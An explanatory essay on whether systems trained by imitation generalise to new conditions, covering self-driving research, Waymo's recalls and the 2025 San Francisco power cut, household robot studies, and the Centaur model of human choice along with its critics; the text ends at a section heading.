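
Engineers have tested copied driving on real roads since the late 1980s. More recently, they have tested robots with copied household skills in homes that were new to them. A success rate from such a test is evidence about copying only if we know what the machine copied, what was new to it, and what else its designers built in. A robotaxi, for example, may combine imitation with rules, maps and practice in simulators.

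### Early driving imitators

Dean Pomerleau began developing ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. It was a small neural network that steered a van using a coarse camera image of the road. A later version learned from a few minutes of a person's driving. Because competent drivers rarely go off course, they rarely demonstrate how to recover. Pomerleau therefore had a computer shift and rotate each image to make the van appear off course, then calculate the steering needed to correct it.

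The correction is simple geometry. If the van is *d* metres to the left of the middle and should be back there *l* metres further on, it has to follow an arc with radius

$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

If a car is half a metre too far left, it can return to its path over the next 20 metres by following a gentle right-hand curve with a radius of about 400 metres. The driver never had to make the mistake or the correction.

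ALVINN went on to drive long stretches of highway, but a network trained on one kind of road generally did badly on another, so Pomerleau trained separate networks for different kinds. Shifting the images couldn't help, because it doesn't turn a picture of a highway into one of a dirt track.

The self-driving company Waymo tried copying on a much larger scale. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), its researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained a network on about 30 million examples of human driving, or roughly 60 days at the wheel. Other software gave the network a simplified view from above, with the lanes, route, traffic lights and other road users marked, so it didn't have to interpret camera images.

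Plain behaviour cloning still wasn't good enough. The researchers had to add synthetic mistakes, moving the car off its recorded path and giving it a smooth way back, and penalise collisions and leaving the road. They also hid the car's recent path in some of the training examples, because the network could otherwise just continue that path, a form of causal confusion. The improved network could drive a real car, but part of what it had learned did not come from copying drivers.

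In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues (2019) trained driving models to imitate a program in one simulated town, then tested them there and in a second town. In regular traffic, their best model completed 83% of its drives in the first town and 49% in the second. In dense traffic, it completed only 42% even in the first town, and 23% in the second. More data didn't reliably help, because most of it showed uneventful driving. Some cars stopped and never started again, because a stopped car in the training data was usually still stopped a moment later.

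*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. Copying alone did well in easy situations that the records covered thoroughly. The researchers then added reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and training favours actions that earn a higher score. The score penalised collisions and leaving the road. Adding this training cut failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%.

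### What a Waymo car relies on

Waymo's robotaxis are a poor test of pure imitation. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company at first used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a traffic light turned green. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a newer system built around one large model, which supports the Driver (the software that controls the car), a simulator for training and testing the Driver, and a "Critic" that evaluates the Driver's performance.

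Recorded traffic is of limited use for this training because the other cars in a recording don't respond to the Driver. In a blog post on what it has learned about AI, Waymo (2026) says it uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts, so that the Driver can learn from the consequences of its actions through reinforcement learning. The company admits that it can't find every rare case on the road and hopes to encounter some in simulation first. Its latest simulator, the World Model, generates the images that the car's cameras and laser scanners would produce (Waymo, 2026). In one example, a simulation starts from a real event and continues with generated images as the Driver avoids a vehicle going the wrong way.

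Simulation moves part of the copying problem from the car to the traffic around it, because simulated drivers and pedestrians have to react as real ones would, even in situations that Waymo has rarely or never recorded. If a simulated driver brakes calmly where a real one would panic and swerve, Waymo's driving software may practise the wrong response.

Some of Waymo's competitors rely more heavily on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model does everything from interpreting the camera images to controlling the car. A Waymo executive told Axios that this introduces risks, although Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. If such a system learned mainly from human driving, its failures would be easier to trace to copying. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's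 Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. An investigation alone doesn't show that the car had a fault, or that copying caused it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day. At first sight, this looks like a clear case of an imitator facing a situation its designers hadn't foreseen.

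Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, and that they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. During the power cut, so many cars did this at once that requests piled up and cars stood waiting for answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

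A system in which cars ask staff for help can fail suddenly when requests surge, even if each request is as easy to answer as usual. If 30 staff can each answer one request a minute, hardly any car waits when ten requests arrive each minute. If a power cut raises this to 40, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and a car that asks after an hour has 600 requests ahead of it and waits 20 minutes.

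Estimates that treat unusual scenes as independent events also have this weakness. They may correctly predict how often a car will meet a dark signal over a year, but they leave out the possibility that hundreds of cars will meet one in the same hour, with far too few people available to help.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes in Waymo's data. We can't divide this by the 7,000 signals to get a failure rate, because one car could stop several times, and not necessarily at a dark signal. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. San Francisco acknowledged in a filing to the state regulator that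 its records were too incomplete to show the full effect on emergency services.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. I think that is mostly right. The cars handled many dark junctions by following a human-written rule, so their success there is little evidence for or against copying. The fallback broke down. Stopping to ask a person is sensible when one car is unsure, but a stopped car is a hazard when an ambulance is behind it.

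Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also put out the traffic lights, but it might leave rubble in the road and cut the cars off from remote staff as well, which a fix for blackouts wouldn't address.

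### Buses, floods and roadworks

Waymo's recalls show in more detail what goes wrong inside the cars. In the United States, drivers generally have to wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that two parts of the software together caused the behaviour. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This design caused no such behaviour until a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

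The rule about obstructing buses began to receive different input from another part of the car. This had much the same effect as a change outside the car, although the rule and the buses had stayed the same. Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September and updated all 3,067 affected systems in November. By then the police had issued 12 citations, but there had been no collisions.

Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. A system that copied those drivers faithfully would commit the same offence about as often.

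Flooded roads are a closer match for the icy road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it possibly couldn't cross, and slow down without stopping. The car had detected the danger, so better detection of unfamiliar scenes wouldn't have been enough. According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate, which narrowed their domain until the company could develop a proper fix.

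Errors at roadworks have proved harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the roadworks, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

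Waymo recalled 3,871 systems. It improved the software's recognition of roadworks and made the cars slow down if they might be inside a construction zone. It also changed how they weighed roadworks against other hazards, and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

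California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the repeated incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo already knew about the problem from at least 13 earlier examples and had changed its software because of them. But each site has its own arrangement of signs, cones and closed lanes, so a fix that works at known sites may not work at the next one.

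These failures don't mean that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers overall. Accidents involving them in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but the Los Angeles Times found that their crash rate per mile is falling. Potter cites Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a comparison of death rates would require 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's cars had driven only about 200 million driverless miles.

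All of those miles also come from places and conditions that Waymo chose. It runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, and before the November pause it offered freeway trips in only five. The record is good evidence of competence within that domain, but not that a model fitted to human driving could handle any road, because the domain is limited and the cars use so much besides human driving.

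### Robots in new rooms

Tests with robot arms are cleaner because many of the arms learn almost entirely from demonstrations, and researchers can choose exactly which rooms and objects to leave out of training.

Fanqi Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, compared recording more demonstrations in the same places with recording them in more places and with more objects. Adding places and objects helped far more. Once each place had enough demonstrations, further ones there made almost no difference. Performance in new settings improved roughly as a power law with the number of training settings. If the exponent were one half, for example, a team would need four times as many training settings to halve the robot's shortfall from perfect performance.

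Four people needed only one afternoon to collect enough demonstrations for two tasks, which the robot then performed successfully about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. So a new room need not be much of an obstacle for a single skill. If the training rooms vary in lighting, table height and clutter, a new room will often resemble some of them in each of the ways that matter to the task, so testing the robot there is interpolation in the working sense.

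In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence extended this to whole homes with a model called π0.5. The model learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and a large amount of web data. In homes where it had not trained, it could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom. It performed better as the number of training homes increased, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a model that had also trained in the test home. But it still made frequent mistakes, and the chores were similar in kind to those it had practised.

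### Demonstrators who couldn't see the hole

The way people demonstrate a skill can make it easier to carry over. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people guide a robot arm to push pegs of various shapes into matching holes. Some people had a clear view through cameras on the robot's wrist. For others, software covered the hole in the live video, so they had to feel their way in. In both cases, the robot trained on the uncovered video.

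People with a clear view took 61 to 97 steps on average, depending on the shape, while the "blindfolded" ones took 74 to 194. The slower, clumsier demonstrations still made much better training data, as shown by the success rates of robots trained only on a square and a star.

| What the demonstrators saw | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
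| Picture with moderate noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Picture with heavy noise | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Picture with severe noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole covered | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

In the main tests, the robot made 24 attempts with each shape, so chance may explain differences of a few percentage points, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between 20% and 100%. When the noise was severe, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot learned little from them.

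A person who can see a star-shaped hole turns the peg to fit the star and pushes. A robot that copies those movements has no example of what to do with an elliptical hole, because the movements depend on the star. A person who can't see the hole nudges and twists the peg until it drops in, which works for an ellipse too. The robot needs some memory to copy this search, because its next movement depends on what it has already tried. Zisselman and colleagues used a network with memory both for the robots that copied people who could see the hole and for those that copied people who couldn't.

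With the blindfold, the model gets visual information that the demonstrator lacks, the opposite of the case where the driver hears about police checks on the radio and the model doesn't. Because the demonstrator's movements can't depend on the sight of the hole, the model has less opportunity to tie them to a particular shape. The blindfold also helped on the familiar shapes, where Zisselman and colleagues think it made the robot less sensitive to changes in lighting and small control errors.

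Longer demonstrations contain more steps, so the benefit might simply have come from more data. The researchers checked this with a video game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Some players saw the whole maze and others saw only the area around the mouse. Imitators of both groups did well in the mazes they had trained on, but only imitators of the players with a limited view kept improving in new mazes. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of demonstrations by players with a full view, so that both groups supplied the same number of steps, the imitator still failed to carry the skill over.

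They also proved a bound on how far an imitator's average score on new tasks falls short of the best possible score. Leaving out constants and minor terms, it is

$$RH\left(\mathcal{E} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\ln(|A|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\ln(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

*R* is the highest possible score, *H* the number of steps, |*A*| the number of actions and |Π| the number of candidate rules. δ sets the confidence level of the bound, and 𝓔 covers the demonstrator's mistakes and the imitator's errors on the training data. The quantities of interest are *m*, the number of different tasks in the records, *n*, the number of demonstrations of each, and *I*, how much information about the particular task the demonstrator uses.

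More demonstrations of the same tasks shrink only the last term, which fits what Lin and colleagues found when they recorded more demonstrations in the same rooms. The middle term shrinks if the designer adds tasks or if the demonstrator knows less about each one. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely mazes. A player who recognises the exact maze has ten bits of information, while one who can only narrow it down to 32 possibilities has five. Halving *I* reduces the middle term as much as doubling the number of recorded mazes would.

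The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If a task takes 60 steps and is worth one point, the expression in the large brackets must be below 1/60 before the bound rules out total failure. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible actions, as in the maze game, whereas the robot moves continuously. Finally, it assumes that the new tasks come from the same source as the recorded ones, so it would cover another maze from the same game but not a different game.

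The method also makes the robot a less faithful copy of normal human behaviour. A robot trained with the hole covered closely copies a person who can't see the hole, but it is a poor guide to how the same person would insert a peg with a clear view. The method improves competence in new cases by getting people to behave in a way that depends less on the case. Designers must also find a suitable blindfold for each kind of task. If it hides too little, people don't search, and if it hides too much, they move almost at random.

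### New tasks

A new peg, kitchen or maze leaves the goal the same. Changes to the task itself are harder to handle, and Gao and colleagues note that the task, environment and body can change together, which makes it difficult to identify what the robot has to relearn. They imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that cup, or the arm may have moved too late. A low success rate in a new kitchen doesn't by itself show which of these went wrong. A different arm may also be physically unable to make a movement that the robot has copied perfectly.

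Some of the most careful tests on new tasks come from a 2025 Toyota Research Institute study of what it calls large behaviour models, single networks trained on demonstrations of many manual tasks. The institute trained its models on about 1,700 hours of robot data and compared them with networks that had each learned only one task. It ran the trials in random order and didn't tell the people running them which network was in control, so their expectations couldn't influence the results.

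Broad training made the robots more reliable and let them learn a new task from about a third to a fifth as many demonstrations as a network trained from scratch. They still needed demonstrations of the new task, whereas Lin and colleagues' robots needed no further demonstrations for a new room.

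## Do models fitted to human choices predict people in new experiments?

The household robots handled new rooms more easily than new tasks. Researchers can test models of human choice in a similar way, by changing either the people or the questions. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that predict how much a gamble is worth to somebody.

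### Putting a price on a gamble

In these experiments, a participant looks at a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing, and names the certain sum they would find equally attractive. One person might say $3 and another $4. Andrews and colleagues collected such answers from 44 groups of participants, or subject pools, in 14 published papers. Thirty of the pools came from one paper, which compared risk-taking across countries.

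They compared theories from economics with flexible learning algorithms. Expected utility theory, in the form they used, has one adjustable number, which sets how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. Cumulative prospect theory has four adjustable numbers and values a lottery at

$$w(p)\,v(z_1) + (1-w(p))\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

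Here *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the prizes and *p* is the chance of winning *z*<sub>1</sub>. The function *v* converts a dollar amount into its value to the person, and *w* converts the stated probability into the weight the person gives it. For example, if δ is 0.8 and γ is 0.6, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 18% and a 90% chance gets a weight of about 75%.

The two flexible algorithms were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies mostly on the answers to similar lotteries. Neither contains any assumption about how people treat risk.

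When Andrews and colleagues tested the models on held-out answers from the same pool, both flexible algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. But prospect theory's error was on average only 6% larger than the random forest's.

They then fitted each model to one pool and used it to predict another. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the best result anybody could have hoped for:

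$$\text{normalised transfer error} = \frac{\text{error on the new pool after fitting to the old one}}{\text{lowest error of any of the models when fitted to the new pool}}$$

A score of 1 means that the borrowed model predicts the new pool as well as the best model fitted to that pool directly, and a score of 2 means that its error is twice as large. Prospect theory's scores ran from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th, while the random forest's ran from 1.02 to 6.42. The random forest therefore carried over less reliably, although a held-out test within a single pool would have favoured it.

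### New people and new lotteries

The pools differed in who took part and which lotteries they valued. The 30-country study makes it possible to separate the two, because 29 of its pools valued the same 27 lotteries and the last valued 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues moved models between these countries, the ranges of raw error were indistinguishable. Some difference remained on the normalised measure, but it was smaller than before.

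New lotteries, a form of covariate shift, are the main reason flexible algorithms such as the random forest lose more accuracy than other models. New people also give different answers, which is a concept shift, but this reduces every model's accuracy about equally.

Andrews and colleagues give an invented example. One pool of subjects values a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and both expected utility theory and a simple decision tree can fit that answer exactly. If a second pool values the same lottery at $4, both fitted models are wrong by $1. A third pool values a different lottery, which pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility theory predicts a little under $11, but the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

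The real data fit this explanation. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory, using only facts about the lotteries and the number of answers. These facts cut the squared error of their prediction by 70%. A simple rule predicted that the random forest's error would be about 5.5 times prospect theory's when every lottery in the training pool had the same two prizes, and 1.4 times otherwise.

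A pool with only one pair of prizes contains no evidence of how people respond to larger ones. Prospect theory makes up for the missing data with an assumption about how prizes and probabilities combine, which was good enough for these lotteries. The flexible algorithms need more varied data. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three pools instead of one, the gap between the two kinds of model narrowed.

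In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected online choices between pairs of gambles, covering roughly 10,000 different problems. With that much data, neural networks predicted held-out choices better than the established theories did.

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Tobias Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on this dataset with models trained on laboratory data. They found that the online participants had chosen closer to 50–50 even when one gamble was plainly better, and suspected that these people had decided more carelessly or erratically. To test this, they added structured noise to a network trained on laboratory choices. The network then predicted the online choices better than any other model that hadn't been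 trained on them.

The lesson from the lotteries has a limit, because a model fitted to data that cover the questions very well can still learn the habits of one group of people in one setting. In the 30-country study, all the models predicted less accurately when the people changed, and by a similar amount.

### A model of 160 experiments

Prospect theory covers gambles but not memory or learning. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build one model for all of these. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as plain text, with the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

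They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on these transcripts. They kept its original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses. Centaur is therefore behaviour cloning, but it starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new people and then on experiments that differed increasingly from the training data. The table gives the average loss per response, where lower is better. The specialised models are theories that psychologists built for each kind of task.

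| What was new | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Type of task (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur predicted new people better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. But those models were at a disadvantage, because they had to predict people whose choices they had not been fitted to. Psychologists usually fit such a model to one person's choices and test it on the same person's later choices.

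The test with a new cover story used the "two-step task". In the usual version, which Psych-101 contained, participants choose between two spaceships and then look for treasure on the planet where they land. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. The test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. If the story doesn't affect how people choose, this is interpolation by the working definition.

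The next test was a three-option bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly between options that pay out by chance, like slot machines with different odds. Psych-101 contained bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so the new task fell within the range it covered. The specialised model was also a weak baseline here, with a loss of 0.98 compared with 1.10 for guessing evenly among the three options.

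Logical reasoning was further from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had excluded all such studies. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers to each question. If these did too, giving each answer equal probability would produce a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. Fine-tuning clearly improved on Llama's predictions, but perhaps mainly by making the model less confident in the correct answer. That would improve predictions for people who often answer incorrectly, even if the model hadn't learned which wrong answers they prefer.

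Binz and colleagues also report good results on six further kinds of experiment absent from the training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Together, the tests show that Centaur's fit extends beyond the exact experiments it was trained on, but the best evidence comes from experiments that closely resemble them.

### Predicting a choice and producing a session

All figures in the table come from tests in which Centaur saw a participant's real earlier choices and predicted the next one. A researcher who wants to replace participants needs the model to generate a whole session of believable choices. Each choice is then based on the model's own earlier choices, so its errors can compound.

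Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why a model that predicts people's next choices well may not simulate a whole session well. Their point can be shown with a two-option bandit task in which the first option pays out more often until the odds suddenly reverse. A participant picks the first option 55 times, notices the change and then picks the second 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the participant's last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right, missing only the switch. But when the model produces its own session, it never switches, because it only repeats its own last choice, and the brake-light rule fails for the same reason.

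Namazova and colleagues then gave Centaur a task of this kind. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds reversed after 50 of the 100 trials. For comparison, they used a simple learner that keeps an estimate *V* of each option's value and updates it after every reward *r*:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

With α set to 0.5, each result moves the learner's estimate halfway towards that result. After a few poor results, the learner mostly stops choosing an option it used to favour.

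Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than an assistant version of Llama did, but when the two models produced their own sessions, Llama's looked more like the learner's. Centaur responded weakly to the reversal on average. In some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end, and in others it switched between the two as if choosing at random. The comparison data came from the simulated learner rather than from people, so this test doesn't measure how closely either model matches a human. But people change their choices within several trials of such a reversal, so a run that never changes is clearly unlike human behaviour.

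Namazova and colleagues did have human data for the horizon task. Participants first make four choices that the experimenter dictates, then one or six free choices. With six choices left, trying the less familiar option is useful because there is time to use what one learns, and people do explore more in that case. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialised model. But when it did the task itself, it did not explore more with six choices left, and its choices did not improve over the six trials as people's did.

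This seems to conflict with the original paper, in which Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on the same task and found human-like results. But they measured the total reward and a parameter for how strongly the model favours the less familiar option, while Namazova and colleagues counted how often it chose the better option at each point. A model could match people on the overall measures and still make its good and bad choices at different times.

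Binz and colleagues also had Centaur produce sessions of the two-step task. In that task, some people repeat whatever choice was recently rewarded, while others work out which spaceship is likely to reach the better planet. Centaur's sessions included both types and mixtures of the two. This is good evidence that it doesn't just imitate an average participant, at least in a task well represented in its training data.

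The last task used by Namazova and colleagues, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in the data used to train Centaur. Participants must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur was more likely than the 75 or so undergraduates tested to stick to a rule after learning that it was wrong, and to drop a rule that was working. A specialised model predicted the students' choices better and produced sessions more like theirs, but it had a considerable advantage because Namazova and colleagues had fitted it to data from 300 other students doing the same test. The result shows that Centaur couldn't replace such a study, but it doesn't show that the specialised model would do better on an unfamiliar task.

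### Whether Centaur uses the instructions

In most experiments, the instructions determine what a sensible participant does. If they change from "win as many points as you can" to "win as few as you can", people reverse their choices. A model that predicts the next choice from the previous ones can score well without using the instructions, because the previous choices already reflect them.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by altering Centaur's input, including by removing the instructions in one condition. They argue that the model doesn't properly understand the instructions. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, they suspect that it overfitted the data. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar doubt. If these critics are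 right, the model is most likely to fail in experiments with new instructions and no human choices to learn from, which is where a simulator would be most useful.

It is also unclear how much Centaur's performance depends on its training on human choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models retrieved information about how the two-step task works, but no special training on it. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference wasn't statistically significant. Centaur's success with the magic carpets may therefore depend less on the spaceship data than it seems.

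Other critics complain that Centaur can do things no person could, such as recalling too many digits and responding with superhuman reaction times (Science, 2025). Most people can repeat only about seven digits after one hearing. A language model has the whole list in its input, so training has to teach it to forget as people do, however long the list is. The simulated autopilots had a similar flaw, since they flew more smoothly than the pilots they copied.

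Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that Centaur and the participants did not really take the same tests. The participants often saw pictures and had to respond in time, while Centaur received a written description. Nobody had tested whether people would behave the same way when given the text-only versions. The difference matters for understanding how Centaur works, but a description could still be enough to predict what people do in the original test.

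*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) argues that Centaur performs the same task in all 160 experiments, which is to continue a story about somebody in an experiment. The paper concludes that Centaur isn't a general model of the mind. It accepts that Centaur may keep getting better at predicting such stories, but only for behaviour that is preserved when translated into text. That condition usefully describes Centaur's observed domain. A sudden noise, a tired arm or an awkward silence may affect people in ways that no transcript captures.

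### Using an imperfect simulator

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) partly reply to the critics in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. The group includes Eric Schulz, the senior author of the Centaur paper. They accept that Centaur's behaviour differs from people's in places, and ask whether it can still help researchers find theories that are true of people.

Their program starts with two theories of how shoppers choose between products that have several ratings, some more reliable than others. One theory is that people decide by the most reliable rating on which the products differ, and the other is that they count how many ratings favour each product. A language model designs experiments to distinguish the theories, Centaur simulates the participants' choices, and the program rewrites whichever theory predicts those choices less well. The program repeated this cycle 25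 times.

Jagadish and colleagues then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people, measuring the error in the predicted share of choices for each product. The typical error was about 14 percentage points for one final theory and 18 for the other, compared with 33 and 40 for the two starting theories. Theories that the same program had found using human participants had an error of about 13 points, but they had the advantage of being developed on the same ten experiments.

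A simulator can be useful here despite its errors because the program mostly depends on identifying which of two theories is closer to the truth. Suppose one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose a product and the other predicts 30%. If the real share is 75%, a simulator that gives 62% is badly off, but its result is still closer to the better theory's prediction. If the theories had predicted 75% and 65%, the same result would have made the wrong theory look better.

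The test also suited Centaur. Its training data included a similar task with yes-or-no ratings. Participants received no feedback, and each choice was independent of the one before, so the problems that Namazova and colleagues found in long sessions couldn't arise. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when an experiment moves far from Centaur's training data or when the competing theories make similar predictions. Their result is good evidence that a simulator can narrow down ideas close to its training data, but researchers still need to check those ideas on people.

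### A larger test and a side effect of post-training

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test so far in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They invited researchers to contribute experiments to a new dataset, Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. It has about 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101 and a wider range of ages, nationalities and tasks. The new tasks include judging whether a word exists, spotting fraudulent emails and deciding whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

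On the many tasks that were absent from its training data, Centaur fitted people's responses better than it had before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The true average is probably between about 0.1 and 0.5. This effect is conventionally small, but it is the strongest evidence that training on human choices in some experiments helps with others. Other researchers contributed these experiments later, so Centaur's makers could not have chosen its training data to suit them. However, the test gave Centaur each person's real earlier responses, so it doesn't address the objection that Centaur does poorly when it generates a whole session itself.

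Binz and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions in three open model families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. The post-trained version was worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. Fit fell by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that can also process images.

Part of the explanation could be that post-trained models are more certain of their answers, while people vary. But post-training also changes which answers the models favour. Binz and colleagues found that a model's most likely answer matched people's choices less often after post-training, which greater certainty alone would not cause.

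The effect was largest in tasks about language and reasoning, where people often rely on rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes. A base model can pick up those mistakes from human writing. Post-training for correct answers may remove them, making the model more competent but less like people. Centaur's fine-tuning is also post-training, but it had the opposite effect because it trained the model to predict people's choices.

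Newer base models in the Qwen family predict people better than older ones, but the loss from post-training has grown from one generation to the next:

| Generation | Loss of fit from instruction training (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Researchers often try to make a model more human-like by describing the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis. Depending on the model, the interview made predictions of that person's choices anywhere from 0.02 standard deviations worse to 0.02 better. The interviews helped no more in studies of how behaviour changes as children grow up, where age is known to matter.

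## Can a prompted language model stand in for people under rules nobody has tested?

Centaur's makers trained it on millions of recorded choices. Many researchers instead use an ordinary language model, which is cheaper. They write a prompt that describes a person and a situation, ask how that person would respond, and repeat this for hundreds of invented people. A government could try out a new tax rule this way without recruiting anybody.

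A simulated study is worth running only where no human result exists, because otherwise the researcher could look up the answer. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) use this to argue against simulated studies in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Psychologists run a study because its set-up is new, so the model has to respond as people would in a set-up missing from its training text. They think nobody should expect a language model to extrapolate in this way.

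Supporters usually justify this with what Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call "validate-then-simulate". Researchers show that a model reproduces some known human results, then use it in a related setting where they have none. Drawing on a sample of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, Hullman and colleagues argue that such a check can't rule out systematic errors in the new setting. The check's value depends on what differs between the two settings, which could be the people, the wording, the rules or the whole type of task.

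### Results the model may have read

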